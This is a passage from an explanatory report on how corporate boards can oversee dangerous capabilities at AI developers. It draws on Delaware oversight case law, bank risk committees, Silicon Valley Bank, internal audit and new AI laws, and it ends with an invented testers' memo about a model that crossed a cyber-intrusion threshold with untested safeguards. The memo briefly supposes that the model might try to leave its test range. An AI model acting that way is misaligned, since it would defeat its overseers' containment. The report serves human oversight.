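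In February 2026, 30 years after *Caremark*, Marchand's suit became the first oversight claim to reach trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026). Andy Kollman, a Blue Bell executive, testified that the company found possible listeria in its ice cream in 2011 and that the chief executive at the time stopped further testing and sold the products (Bloomberg Law, *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing*, 2026). If his testimony is accurate, a reporting system that ran only through the chief executive would not have helped the board. When the trial ended in late March, Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) predicted that the directors would win, though their testimony had made the court doubt Blue Bell's system for reporting warning signs. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

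### When a report becomes a red flag

Boeing's directors have faced both kinds of oversight claim. After two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, stockholders argued that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and received no regular safety reports. In 2021 the court let the claims against the directors proceed. The case settled for $237.5 million, one of the largest settlements in a suit of this kind, according to *Duty of Oversight* (2026). The company also created an Aerospace Safety Committee, promised to have at least three directors with relevant expertise and separated the jobs of chief executive and board chair.

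In January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Stockholders sued again, but this time they couldn't say that the board had no system for overseeing safety. The safety committee had met at least 23 times in about two and a half years. It received a register of safety risks and reports on employees' complaints, and Boeing aimed to tell directors of serious incidents within 24 hours where practicable. The stockholders argued instead that the board had ignored many warnings in those reports. Zurn (2026) dismissed the case in August in *In re the Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*.

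A report counts as a red flag only if it reaches the directors, indicates illegality or serious damage to the company so clearly that they need to act, and is closely connected to the harm that follows. Directors are liable only if they consciously ignore a red flag. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) notes that the complaint spent 95 pages on alleged red flags without meeting this test. Many concerned problems unrelated to the door panel. Zurn warned that the stockholders' theory would turn the depth of Boeing's reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty".

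The Boeing ruling should reassure directors who fear that every warning they read adds to their legal exposure. But it is poor evidence that Boeing's oversight system worked, because the court was judging the directors' good faith. The panel came off even though the board had a committee and received many reports.

Suppose the invented company releases its model without testing the safeguards, and criminals use it in the wave of ransomware attacks. The testers' note would be strong evidence against directors who had read it, because it gave the score and the threshold and concerned the same kind of harm. Directors who had read only the executive's softened summary, "Cyber evaluation complete, safeguards on schedule", could truthfully say that they had not ignored a warning, but they would then have to show that they had tried to set up a system that would bring them the note.

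### What officers owe the board

Until 2023, Delaware courts had applied the duty of oversight mainly to directors. In January 2023, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster ruled in a case about McDonald's that officers, meaning a company's senior executives, owe it too. Stockholders had accused the company's former head of human resources, David Fairhurst, of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. Laster held that officers must make a good-faith effort to gather information about their own area and must report warning signs upward. An officer may also have to report a sufficiently serious sign in someone else's area. The court later dismissed the case because the board had tried to deal with the harassment.

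The ruling supports the rule that the invented company's head of safety may comment on a tester's note but may not hold it back. An executive who knew that the model had crossed the threshold and deliberately kept this from the board would risk being sued personally. An honest but clumsy summary would not support such a claim, because stockholders must prove bad faith by officers, just as they must for directors. The testers probably aren't officers, which is one reason to give them a written duty to report.

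### How rarely such claims succeed

Several oversight claims survived motions to dismiss in the two years after *Marchand*. Since 2023, the Court of Chancery has dismissed claims against directors of several companies, but not in every case. Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (2026) reports that in September 2025 the court let claims proceed against directors and officers of the drug maker Teligent. In January 2026, the court also let claims proceed that leaders of the property company eXp had ignored sexual misconduct.

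An oversight claim that survives a motion to dismiss often leads to a settlement. Bloomberg Law reports that directors and officers of the drug distributor Cencora settled for $111 million and those of Meta for $190 million. Oversight claims can therefore be expensive, but since nobody has yet won one at trial, these settlements are little guide to what conduct a court would punish.

Changes in the law may make claims rarer still. In 2025 Delaware narrowed stockholders' access to companies' internal documents, which makes formal board papers more important. Texas, which is competing with Delaware to attract companies, presumes by law that directors acted in good faith, so a stockholder there has to show fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of law. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives directors a good reason to form a committee and keep minutes, but only a weak reason to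 make the committee effective.

### How a risk committee works

A risk committee starts from the board's risk appetite, the amount and kind of risk the board has said it will accept. A statement like "We have a low appetite for catastrophic risk" is too vague to constrain anyone. The invented company's board could instead adopt the committee's default for this release as a standing rule that no model above a capability threshold is released with untested safeguards. Both an executive and a director with no technical training can tell whether a planned release would break that rule.

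The committee then needs indicators, a few measurements that show whether the company is staying within its risk appetite. Each has a level at which management must explain itself and a worse level at which the committee must decide what to do. The invented company's indicators measure its safeguards, because the notification triggers already cover the model's abilities.

| Indicator | Management explains | Committee decides |
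|---|---|---|
| Share of internal model runs that the monitoring system covers | Below 98% | Below 90% |
| Time since skilled testers last tried to get past the safeguards | 60 days | 120 days |
| Serious alerts in a month that nobody explained within a day | 1 | 3 |
| Security fixes past their deadline | 2 | 5 |

Directors can read such a table in a minute, and a number that gets worse for three quarters in a row may worry them before it reaches a limit. But indicators cover only what somebody thought to measure, so the committee also needs a short written account each quarter of what has changed and what most worries the safety staff. Between meetings, it needs notice of anything that can't wait.

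The committee should spend part of every meeting with the head of safety, and sometimes the testers, after the other executives have left. When these private sessions are routine, nobody has to request one, and the chief executive can't tell from the calendar that something is wrong. The chair can use them to ask whether anyone changed the report before it reached the committee.

Minutes let people check the board's discussion later. They should record the risk, the decision, who must carry it out and by when. At Boeing, the board's records covered the diagnosis of a problem and the response as well as the risk itself, which Debevoise thinks helped to show that the oversight system was working. Company lawyers often prefer brief minutes because an opponent may read them in court. But if the minutes don't mention a matter, a court may infer that nobody discussed it, as the justices did in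 Blue Bell's case.

### What bank directors should receive

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators found that many large banks had been unable to add up quickly how much they stood to lose if a particular borrower or market failed. The Basel Committee, through which the world's bank regulators set common standards, responded in 2013 with *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting*. Under these principles, risk reports should be accurate, complete, clear and frequent enough, and should reach the right people. Banks should report more often in a crisis, when figures from the day before may be useless.

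Under the Basel principles, directors should also decide what information they need and complain when they don't get it. They should know what a report leaves out and why. An AI company's board could adopt this second rule almost unchanged by requiring every report on a capability result to list the tests that nobody has run.

US rules require a large bank to have a risk committee that meets at least quarterly and keeps records. The bank's chief risk officer must report to both that committee and the chief executive. Under the Federal Reserve's February 2021 guidance on board effectiveness, written for bank holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets, directors should tell management what information they want and support the independence of risk staff and internal auditors. Directors may miss important information if they have too much to read, and when the Fed first proposed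 the guidance in 2017, it noted that the quantity and complexity of the papers could overwhelm a board.

Banks have found these standards hard to meet. In 2023, seven years after the deadline for the largest banks, the Basel Committee found that only two of the 31 banks it assessed fully complied with all the principles. AI companies would also struggle to produce the figures, because nobody can calculate how much damage a model might do in the way a bank calculates its daily losses on bonds. They can more easily adopt the rules about who reports to whom.

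### What Silicon Valley Bank's directors heard

Silicon Valley Bank failed on March 10, 2023, after customers withdrew more than $40 billion in a day. It had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of its supervision of the bank, led by Michael Barr, found that management had not given the full board adequate information about the bank's risks. Until November 2022, management's updates did not properly highlight the danger that the bank would run short of cash, though conditions had been getting worse for months.

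The bank had indicators and limits, but since 2017 it had repeatedly broken its own limit on one measure of interest-rate risk. In April 2022 managers changed the model's assumptions about how long customers would keep their money in the bank, with little evidence to support the change. This lowered the reported risk, although the bank still held the same bonds. When the bank's tests showed that it might not have enough cash in a crisis, managers relaxed the assumptions behind those tests too.

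The invented company could do the same by counting a success only if the model finished the exercise within an hour. The model's score might fall from six to four, below the threshold, even though it was as capable as before. There may be good reasons to change a test, so a ban would be a mistake. But only the committee should be able to approve a change to a threshold, limit or scoring rule, and management should report the result under both versions for at least a year.

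Barr also blamed the directors in his review. They had not held management accountable, and executives' pay depended on short-term profits rather than on how well they managed risk. The bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022. Its risk committee met 18 times that year, according to its annual statement to shareholders, compared with seven the year before. Frequent meetings can't make up for poor information, and they may give directors the impression that someone is handling the problem.

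The Fed's supervisors knew about many of the bank's weaknesses but were slow to force it to act. When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as comparable banks. A board that hears a regulator is satisfied should therefore ask when the regulator last examined the company and what it asked the company to fix.

### The case for internal audit

Large companies often divide responsibility for risk into three lines. The people who make and sell the product form the first line and are responsible for its risks. Risk or safety specialists form the second, which helps and challenges the first. Internal auditors form the third. They check whether the other two are doing their jobs, and they report to the board rather than to management. At the invented company, the team that built the model would be the first line and the testers and head of safety would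 be the second, but the company has no third line yet.

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues that AI developers need internal auditors because executives may tell the board only what it wants to hear. The head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's report on how large a risk is. In the invented company, auditors could check whether the testers had chosen the ten exercises before seeing any results, whether the note reached the chair within 24 hours and whether anyone had pressed a tester to change an estimate. They wouldn't repeat the exercises.

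Auditors could also look for dangerous abilities that nobody had tested, or check whether the company was following the intent of its published safety policy or only meeting its formal requirements. Schuett suggests that they sit in on discussions of test results and question interpretations that look biased, since researchers who want to release a model may play down a worrying score without realising it. Employees who are afraid to report a problem to their managers could go to the auditors instead. The auditors are independent of those managers but still belong to the company, so an employee could show them confidential evidence without taking it outside.

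Schuett acknowledges several drawbacks. Audits annoy busy people and can delay a release by weeks or months. Executives may informally influence auditors who are supposed to be independent. The benefits also depend on the individual auditors, and few people know both AI and auditing. Most auditors come from finance, and no standard method yet exists for auditing an AI developer's safety practices. Schuett nevertheless thinks the benefits outweigh these drawbacks.

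The evidence from other industries is encouraging but indirect. Schuett cites studies that link internal audit with stronger controls, better fraud prevention and better information security. That link may exist because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors, and fraud is easier to define than a dangerous capability. Silicon Valley Bank had internal auditors, but the Fed's supervisors criticised their work in May 2022. Schuett also warns that directors who receive uncoordinated reports from auditors, testers and consultants can suffer from "assurance fatigue". The invented company could start with two auditors, one from each profession, and let only the risk committee hire them, set their pay or dismiss them.

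When Schuett last described the industry, in 2024, the leading AI developers did not seem to have internal audit functions or board risk committees. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee now fills part of that gap. Some developers may also have appointed internal auditors without saying so.

### AI laws and internal reporting

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to how banks oversee risk. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta refused. Signatories to its safety and security chapter agree to make specific people responsible for managing severe risks and to have a body such as a board's risk committee oversee those risks. Someone such as the head of internal audit must give that body assurance that the company's methods are adequate. The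 code also sets deadlines for a first report to regulators after a serious incident, ranging from two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also let staff who work on severe risks report a danger anonymously, and must update them each month on what is happening with their report. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses. A tester who thinks an executive has withheld a result can therefore get it to the board without that executive's permission, but if a release is only weeks away, the board may not see the report until after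 it.

From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). A company can't meet that deadline if news takes more than a week to get from one team to another, as it did at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in. The law's definition of an incident might not have covered what OpenAI's responders found, but a company that waits for lawyers to decide whether the law applies before telling anyone senior will use up much of the 72 hours.

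The invented result would not trigger any of these deadlines, because the model never left the test range and nobody was hurt. The feared ransomware attacks would cause $500 million of damage, which is below California's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophic risk, though they would also qualify if they killed or seriously injured more than 50 people. SB 53 could still matter because it requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If the invented company had put its intrusion threshold in that framework, releasing the model without the promised safeguards could break the law. The testers would then be warning the directors of a possible legal violation as well as a danger, and the directors would find it much harder to defend ignoring the note.

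The federal government has so far relied on voluntary promises. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The hiring deadline leaves boards less than a month to decide who the auditors will work for. If the chief executive chooses the auditors and receives their findings first, the directors will depend on management to report its own mistakes. A risk committee can avoid this by signing the contract itself and including a clause that requires the auditors to send every draft to the committee and the executives at the same time.

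## What directors understand about the technology

A risk committee can receive every draft of an auditor's findings and still not understand them. Nobody seems to have tested how well directors interpret AI capability results. The nearest research on directors' knowledge examines their biographies and how they rate their own understanding. Studies of how heads of cybersecurity brief boards are closer to the situation of testers reporting an AI result.

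### Keywords in directors' biographies

Researchers at MIT, including Peter Weill and Stephanie Woerner, tried to measure boards' technical knowledge by searching the biographies of 40,000 directors, among other material, for words that suggested "digital savvy". They defined this as an understanding, gained through experience and education, of how emerging technologies will affect businesses' success over the next decade. They counted a board as digitally savvy if it had at least three such directors. According to *It Pays to Have a Digitally Savvy Board*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review in 2019, 24% of US-listed companies with revenues above $1 billion had such a board, and those companies did about 30% better than their industry peers on several measures.

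Woerner's *Digitally Savvy Boards* reports that when the team repeated the analysis in 2024 with the old keywords, 72% of boards qualified as digitally savvy and the link with performance had disappeared. The team then wrote new keywords focused on recent technologies, including newer kinds of AI, and applied them to 28,779 directors at 2,788 companies. This time 26% of boards qualified. Their companies' return on equity (profit as a share of shareholders' money) averaged 10.9 percentage points above the industry average, while the other companies averaged 3.8 points below it.

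Three directors are unlikely to have produced a gap of almost 15 points. A profitable company can recruit almost anyone it wants, so savvy directors may be a result of success rather than its cause. The companies with savvy boards were also worth far more on the stock market, but investors may have valued them for growth that had little to do with their boards. Woerner says the link vanished because digital knowledge stopped being an advantage once most boards had it. That is possible, but the same pattern would appear if the keywords only picked out whatever successful companies were putting in biographies at the time.

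Also, the MIT team measured business success, not whether directors noticed a danger. A director whose biography mentions machine learning may have sold the technology without ever testing it. Companies rarely claim deeper knowledge for their directors. According to The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges*, 51% of S&P 500 companies disclosed technology skills among their directors as of December 2025, but under 3% disclosed AI expertise.

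### What directors report about themselves

Deloitte's *Progress on AI in the boardroom but room to accelerate* reports an early 2025 survey of 695 people in 56 countries, 84% of them directors and the rest executives. Two-thirds said their boards had "limited to no knowledge or experience" with AI, down from 79% in the previous survey (Marks, Abrash and Probst, 2025, *Governance of AI*). Only 17% said their boards discussed AI at every meeting, and 31% said it was not on the agenda. Most boards (72%) discussed AI with the company's heads of technology, but few (12%) discussed it with the chief risk officer.

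Later surveys suggest that boards are spending more time on the subject. Protiviti's *The Board's AI Moment* (2026) surveyed 772 directors and executives in late 2025. Overall, 26% said AI was on the agenda of every board meeting, as did 55% of those in technology, media and telecommunications. These figures aren't strictly comparable with Deloitte's because the samples and questions differed. In September 2026, 71% of the directors in PwC's *Governing what's next* (2026) named AI as the leading skill their boards needed to strengthen. Yet only 27% thought specialised expertise was very important in a new director, while 81% thought the same of fitting in with the board's culture.

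In the same survey, 82% of directors also saw room to improve board materials. But in Society for Corporate Governance's *C-Suite Weighs In on Board Effectiveness* (2026), only 11% of executives named better materials as a step management could take to help the board, while 32% named greater openness about key risks or internal challenges. If those executives are right, including the bad news in a board paper will help more than improving its layout.

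Deloitte, Protiviti and PwC sell advice to companies and may gain business if boards think they need help. A bigger problem is that the directors rated their own boards and nobody checked their answers. A director who uses a chatbot every day may feel more knowledgeable about AI than one who has read a few evaluation reports and learned how much there is to know. PwC's *Board effectiveness* (2026), a survey of more than 500 executives, shows how much ratings can depend on who gives them. Among executives who sat on the board, 95% rated it excellent or good, compared with 17% of those who rarely dealt with it. PwC suggests that people closer to the board have a more nuanced view, but the first group were also rating themselves.

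Most of these questions concerned ordinary companies that use AI. A director who knows how AI could shorten a bank's queues may know nothing about intrusion exercises. Even the one-third of Deloitte's respondents who thought their boards knew more could therefore have trouble understanding the testers' note.

### Security chiefs in the boardroom

Like an AI company's head of safety, a chief information security officer, who runs a company's defences against hacking, must explain technical dangers that may never materialise to the people who control the budget. For *Beyond the Firewall*, Learmount (2026) interviewed 23 security chiefs, directors, regulators and others. One security chief described directors who nod at a coloured chart but ask only "are we green or red?" Another said that directors ask how many patches, or software fixes, the company installed last month. That number is easy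 to follow, but a company can install many patches and still miss the most important one.

The second security chief had more success after comparing a ransom demand with losing the company's Asia-Pacific operation for a quarter. The chief executive of a healthcare trust told Learmount that the tone changed overnight when an exercise showed that a two-week outage in pathology could kill patients. The invented company's testers can likewise describe ransomware in a hospital as the harm they fear, but they should not present it as the test result, because they haven't shown that the model could cause it.

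Directors may also confuse following the rules with being safe. One of Learmount's interviewees complained that boards treat a security standard published by ISO as protection in itself, and said, "Attackers don't read ISO." Jeffrey Proudfoot and Stuart Madnick reached a similar conclusion in Harvard Business Review (2026) after more than 75 interviews with directors and the executives who report to them. An AI company's directors could make this mistake if they heard that staff had followed the safety policy and assumed the model was safe as a result.

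Surveys suggest that directors and technical staff often have different impressions of their dealings with each other. The figures below come from a poll of 600 directors, covered in both *Boards Are Having the Wrong Conversations About Cybersecurity* (Milică and Pearlson, 2023) and Axios' *Survey* (2022), and from Splunk's *The CISO Report* (2025).

| Statement | Security chiefs | Directors |
|---|---|---|
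| We see eye to eye (2022) | 51% | 69% |
| The company is at risk of a material attack within a year (2022) | 48% | 65% |
| We work very well together on setting security goals (2025) | 61% | 43% |
| We work very well together on reporting progress (2025) | 44% | 29% |
| Compliance is a top measure of the security chief's success (2025) | 15% | 45% |

In 2022, directors viewed their relationship with security chiefs more favorably than the chiefs did, but in 2025 the reverse was true. The two surveys used different questions, and both came from companies that sell security products. Proofpoint's *Cybersecurity* (2022) also took the chiefs' answers from a separate survey, so its figures don't compare two accounts of the same meetings. The safest conclusion is that a cordial meeting doesn't prove either side understood the other. Directors were also more worried than the chiefs in 2022, so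 a lack of technical knowledge doesn't always make people complacent.

Directors have little time to clear up misunderstandings. Security chiefs typically get about 30 minutes a quarter with the board, according to daily.dev's *Only 30 minutes per quarter on cyber risk*, a summary of an industry report. Milică and Pearlson write that directors may avoid difficult questions because they doubt they could phrase them properly or understand the answers. If directors ask no questions after a tester's briefing, they may not have understood it.

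### Green, amber and red

The coloured chart that directors see is often a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Each box has a colour, such as green for low risk or red for high. Directors like it because they can take in 20 risks at once. Cox (2008) showed mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that the colours can mislead them badly. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously rank only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks, in some cases under 10%.

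A matrix's most serious fault is that it can rank two risks in the wrong order. Suppose the invented company divides likelihood at 50% and losses at $500 million. A 45% chance of losing $450 million is low on both scales and therefore green. A 55% chance of losing $10 million is high on one scale and therefore amber. But multiplying likelihood by loss gives an average loss of about $203 million for the green risk, about 37 times the $5.5 million for the amber one. Cox found that a matrix can do worse than random guessing when the more severe risks are also the less likely ones, which is common because companies work hardest to prevent their worst accidents.

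In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) tested the criticism of risk matrices on 12 infections that patients in Canada could catch from blood transfusions. The risks in the "low" boxes differed by a factor of 1,000. But the matrix ranked the real infections in the right order, and the researchers had to generate extra data points to reproduce the reversed ranking. They concluded that people can still use a matrix to inform a decision, as long as they don't base the decision on it alone.

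The wide boxes would be a problem for the invented result even without a reversal. If one box covers every likelihood below 10%, a 1% and a 9% chance of the $500 million ransomware attacks get the same colour. The company's cost-loss calculation justifies a two-week hold only above 4%, so directors couldn't tell from the colour whether the hold is justified.

Colours cause fewer problems when they show only whether the company has crossed a limit it set in advance. If a director asks "green or red?" about the invented model, staff could answer, "Red, because it is above our threshold and nobody has tested the safeguards."

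### Numbers that directors may misread

Research on numeracy suggests that educated people still make simple mistakes with numbers. In 1978 Casscells and colleagues asked 60 doctors and students at Harvard's teaching hospitals how likely it was that someone who tested positive for a disease had it, if the disease affects one person in 1,000 and the test wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. The answer is about 2%, but only 11 people gave it and 27 answered 95%. Directors may do better with financial percentages, which they read every week, but a score on an intrusion exercise is unfamiliar to them.

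A percentage is easy to misread if people don't know what it is a percentage of. When Gigerenzer and colleagues asked people in five cities what a "30% chance of rain tomorrow" meant, New York was the only city where most chose the standard meaning, that it rains on three in ten days like tomorrow. Others thought it would rain for 30% of the day or over 30% of the area. A director who reads "60% on the cyber range" could think the model can break into 60% of companies.

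People also struggle to judge an unfamiliar number on its own. In a 1996 experiment, Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. Those who saw only a pristine one with 10,000 entries offered more than those who saw only one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover, but people who saw both preferred the larger one. Without a comparison, 10,000 entries was hard to judge. A director may likewise read 60% as a mediocre exam mark, so the score needs the threshold and the previous model's score beside it.

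Relative changes exaggerate differences when the starting number is small. A 2011 Cochrane review of 35 studies found that people considered a treatment's benefit larger and more persuasive when they saw it as a relative change rather than an absolute one. Most of this research involved patients and health professionals, and none involved policymakers, so the effect on directors is a guess. The "six times better" figure is also fragile, because it would fall to three times if the invented model's predecessor had completed two exercises instead of one.

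A director could take "passed the evaluation" to mean either that the model completed the intrusion or that the company found it safe. Even in the second sense, a model may pass because the test missed a dangerous ability. Suppose 30 of 100 models have such an ability, and a test detects it in 18 of them with no false alarms. Of the 82 models that pass, 12 have the ability, or about one in seven.

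High percentages can hide the effect of repeated attempts. If safeguards block 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein found in 1978 that people were more willing to wear seat belts when shown the risk over a lifetime of driving than when shown the risk of a single trip.

| Wording | What a director may understand | Plain rewording |
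|---|---|---|
| "The model scored 60% on the cyber range" | It did rather badly, or it can break into 60% of companies | "It completed six of ten practice break-ins. Our limit is five, and the last model completed one." |
| "A sixfold improvement" | It is six times as dangerous | "It completed five more exercises out of ten than the last model." |
| "The model passed the evaluation" | It is safe | "We looked for this ability and did not find it. The test misses about four in ten models that have it." |
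| "The safeguards are 99% effective" | Almost nobody will get through | "One attempt in 100 gets through, and an attacker can try thousands of times." |

The last two rows assume test results that the invented company does not have. Most of the rewordings use counts because people usually understand them better than percentages, though counts can also be more alarming. In an experiment by Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor, 21% of clinicians refused to discharge a psychiatric patient when they read that similar patients had a 20% chance of becoming violent, and 41% refused when they read that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would become violent. Staff should therefore use the same format for reassuring and worrying results.

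### Training, advisers and expert directors

In Protiviti's survey, 55% of directors relied on independent learning, 34% on guest speakers and outside advisers, and only 7% on recruiting new directors. A general course on how AI works is unlikely to help them much with a test result, and its details soon go out of date. Practice looks more promising. Several companies in Learmount's interviews had directors or executives rehearse a ransom demand, and people there thought the exercise won more support for security work. The invented company could give its directors the predecessor's old result, ask each of them to write down what it showed, and let the testers correct the answers. This would take an hour, and the testers would learn which words confuse people before they had anything urgent to report.

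Outside advisers can supply knowledge that would take a director years to acquire, and a committee can choose one specialist for biology and another for hacking. But advisers see only what the company shows them, and they don't vote on the board's decisions.

Proudfoot and Madnick prefer outside advisers to expert directors. They cite a study of 239 directors on cybersecurity committees, of whom only one had a formal education in the subject and 16 had relevant practical experience. They want boards to concentrate on choosing good security executives and judging their performance, rather than on filling this gap. Even a director who lives in Silicon Valley and serves as "the tech and cyber guy" on several boards told them it was hard to keep up. Their advice depends on directors recognising a good executive, which is difficult when the main evidence is the executive's own briefings, because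 a confident delivery may impress directors more than a strong argument.

In 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed that public companies disclose which directors had cybersecurity expertise. Milică and Pearlson expected this to become a requirement, but the SEC dropped it from the final rule in July 2023. The SEC accepted that managers do most of the security work and that directors with broad experience of risk and strategy can often oversee them without being specialists. The final rule instead requires companies to describe how their boards oversee cybersecurity risk.

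The SEC was deciding what all public companies must disclose, and for most of them hacking is one risk among many. Its reasoning applies less well to a company whose main product is the source of the danger. US rules require public companies to disclose whether their audit committee includes a financial expert and, if not, to explain why. An AI developer has at least as good a reason to want someone on its risk committee who can question the design of a test.

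Some evidence suggests that expertise on the board helps. In Splunk's survey, 80% of respondents from boards with a former security chief reported very good or excellent relations on setting security goals, compared with 27% from boards without one, according to ADS's *Splunk and Oxford Economics release The CISO Report 2025*. Among directors who had been security chiefs, 37% worried that their company was doing too little, against an average of 62%. Their confidence may have been justified, or they may have trusted people who thought as they did.

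### When one director knows the subject

The main worry about an expert director is that the other directors will defer to them too readily. In Splunk's survey, 60% of security chiefs said that directors with a security background had more influence on security decisions. That influence is useful if the expert is right, but an expert can miss things, and may have worked in a different part of the field. For example, an accounting professor chaired Enron's audit committee while the company was hiding its debts.

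One board chair told the MIT researchers that a single savvy director "didn't change us much", that two "talked mostly to each other", and that the subject entered every conversation only when there were three. This is one person's recollection, but it fits the 2019 study, which found that companies with one or two savvy directors performed no better than those with none.

Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano both sit on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, where they can check each other's reasoning. Two specialists also have more influence on a small committee than on a full board. When he joined, Christiano wrote that he hoped "to help provide expertise and assistance in a critical moment". His published views on the risk of losing control of AI may lead some colleagues to discount his warnings and others to accept them too readily.

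The invented company's risk committee should recruit at least one director who can judge a test, and choose its own outside adviser for subjects that director doesn't know. After the testers speak on the day 3 call, the chair should ask the other members what they think the result shows before the expert speaks. If a member wrongly thinks the model can break into 60% of companies, the expert can then correct the mistake, which might have stayed hidden if the member had heard the expert first and simply agreed.

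## Writing the memo and presenting it

The invented company's risk committee should have a memo from the testers in front of them when they join the call on day 3. The day 1 note to the chief executive and the chair covered only what had happened. The memo has to support a decision, so it needs more parts, but a director should still be able to read it in two or three minutes.

### The parts of the memo

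| Part | What directors should be able to do after reading it |
|---|---|
| The main finding, in one sentence | Tell a colleague correctly what happened |
| What the testers saw | Separate the facts from the testers' interpretation |
| What it could enable, and for whom | Picture one specific harm and know which steps are guesses |
| Likelihood and confidence | Judge how probable something is, and whether better evidence might change that |
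| What is unknown, and when staff will know | Decide whether the answer is worth waiting for |
| The threshold affected | See which of the company's own rules now applies |
| What staff have done | Notice what nobody has started |
| The options, with their costs | Compare real choices, including doing nothing |
| The recommendation | Accept it, or explain why not |
| Dissent | Question the person who disagrees |
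| What would change the authors' minds | Recognise important news when it comes |
| The date of the next report | Notice if it doesn't arrive |

The memo puts the facts before the interpretation and the options before the recommendation so that directors can form their own view before they read the staff's. ODNI requires intelligence analysts to keep information, assumptions and judgements distinct, and to explain what follows if an important assumption is wrong. In the testers' memo, the important assumption is that the ten exercises were a fair test.

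### The complete memo

Suppose the two-day check found no published solutions to the exercises and no missing tools, so the score is still six out of ten.

> INVENTED EXAMPLE
>
> To: the risk committee. From: the five testers. Day 3. Planned release: day 21.
>
> Finding: The new model can break into machines on a practice network often enough to cross our threshold for stronger safeguards, and nobody has tested those safeguards.
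>
> What we saw: The model completed six of ten exercises. The threshold is five, and the last model completed one. The network had no defenders. The model stayed inside the test range, and no incident has occurred.
>
> What it could enable: A criminal gang that can buy stolen passwords but lacks skilled hackers might use it to spread ransomware through a company or hospital. We have not measured how much it would add to the tools such gangs already have.
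>
> Likelihood: If the exercises were a fair test, it is likely (about 70%) that the model would complete more than half of a larger set. Our estimates of its chance of completing an intrusion against a working security team run from 10% to 70%, and the middle estimate is 30%.
>
> Confidence: We have moderate confidence that the exercises were a fair test, because we read all ten records and found no leaked answers or missing tools. On day 1 our confidence was low. We have low confidence in the estimates about a security team, because nobody has run that test.
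>
> Unknown: By day 17 we will know how the model does against defenders and whether skilled testers can get past the safeguards. Measuring how much it helps criminals would take months.
>
> Threshold: The model crossed our intrusion threshold, so our rules require stronger safeguards before release.
>
> Done: We notified the chief executive and your chair on day 1, checked the records, and booked outside specialists for the remaining tests.
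>
> Options: (A) Release on day 21 regardless. This costs no sales but breaks our rules. (B) Release on day 21 only if you have seen the results of the safeguards tests. This costs nothing if the tests finish on time. (C) Postpone by two weeks now, for about $20 million in lost sales. C is worth the price if it has more than a 4% chance of averting attacks that would cost $500 million, mostly to others. Our estimates of that chance run from 1% to 10%.
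>
> Recommendation: We recommend choosing B today, so that a late test cannot lead to a release with untested safeguards.
>
> Dissent: One of us prefers C. That tester gave the 70% estimate for success against defenders, because in three exercises the model found another way in after its first attempt failed.
>
> What would change our minds: If testers get past the safeguards, we would recommend postponing. If serious attempts all fail, we would support release.
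>
> Next report: We will report on day 17, or within an hour if the model tries to leave the test range.

### Choices in the wording

The heading shows that the memo comes from the testers and that 18 days remain. The finding includes "on a practice network" because a director may repeat that one sentence to someone who never sees the rest of the memo. The second half of the sentence mentions the untested safeguards because they are why the committee has a decision to make.

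Under "What we saw", the testers give the new score alongside the threshold and the last model's score. They use no adjectives, and they state up front that there was no incident. The next line describes a particular kind of gang and what it lacks, so a director with experience of real attacks can object that such gangs are rare or already have better tools. The testers write "might" because nobody has measured uplift.

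The figure 70% appears twice, once as the chance that the model's underlying score is above half and once as one tester's estimate of success against defenders. Directors could easily confuse the two, so the testers say what the number refers to each time. They give each statement of confidence its own sentence and a "because", as researchers at the National Intelligence University do in their model sentences. They also mention that their confidence was low on day 1, since a director who remembered the first note might otherwise wonder which version to believe.

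Under "Unknown", the testers give a date for two answers and say that a third will not come before the release, so the committee knows it will have to decide without an uplift study. Under "Threshold", they state the rule without arguing that the model is dangerous, because the rule applies whether or not it is. Under "Done", they say they have booked specialists but don't describe the safeguards as ready.

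Option A would break the company's rules, but the testers list it because it could happen if nobody made a decision. The recommendation includes the word "today" because a default agreed on day 17 would come too late to affect how quickly anyone works.

The memo includes the dissenter's reason and preferred option as well as their number. The line about changing minds covers both good and bad news. It makes release depend on the safeguards rather than the defended exercises, because a model that loses to one security team may still beat a weaker one. The last line gives the chair a date to start asking questions.

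### Two bad openings

A hyped memo might begin:

> The new model has a 70% chance of breaking into a defended network. As soon as we release it, criminals will use it to cause $500 million of damage. Our safeguards cannot stop them. The board must cancel the launch today.

A dismissive one might begin:

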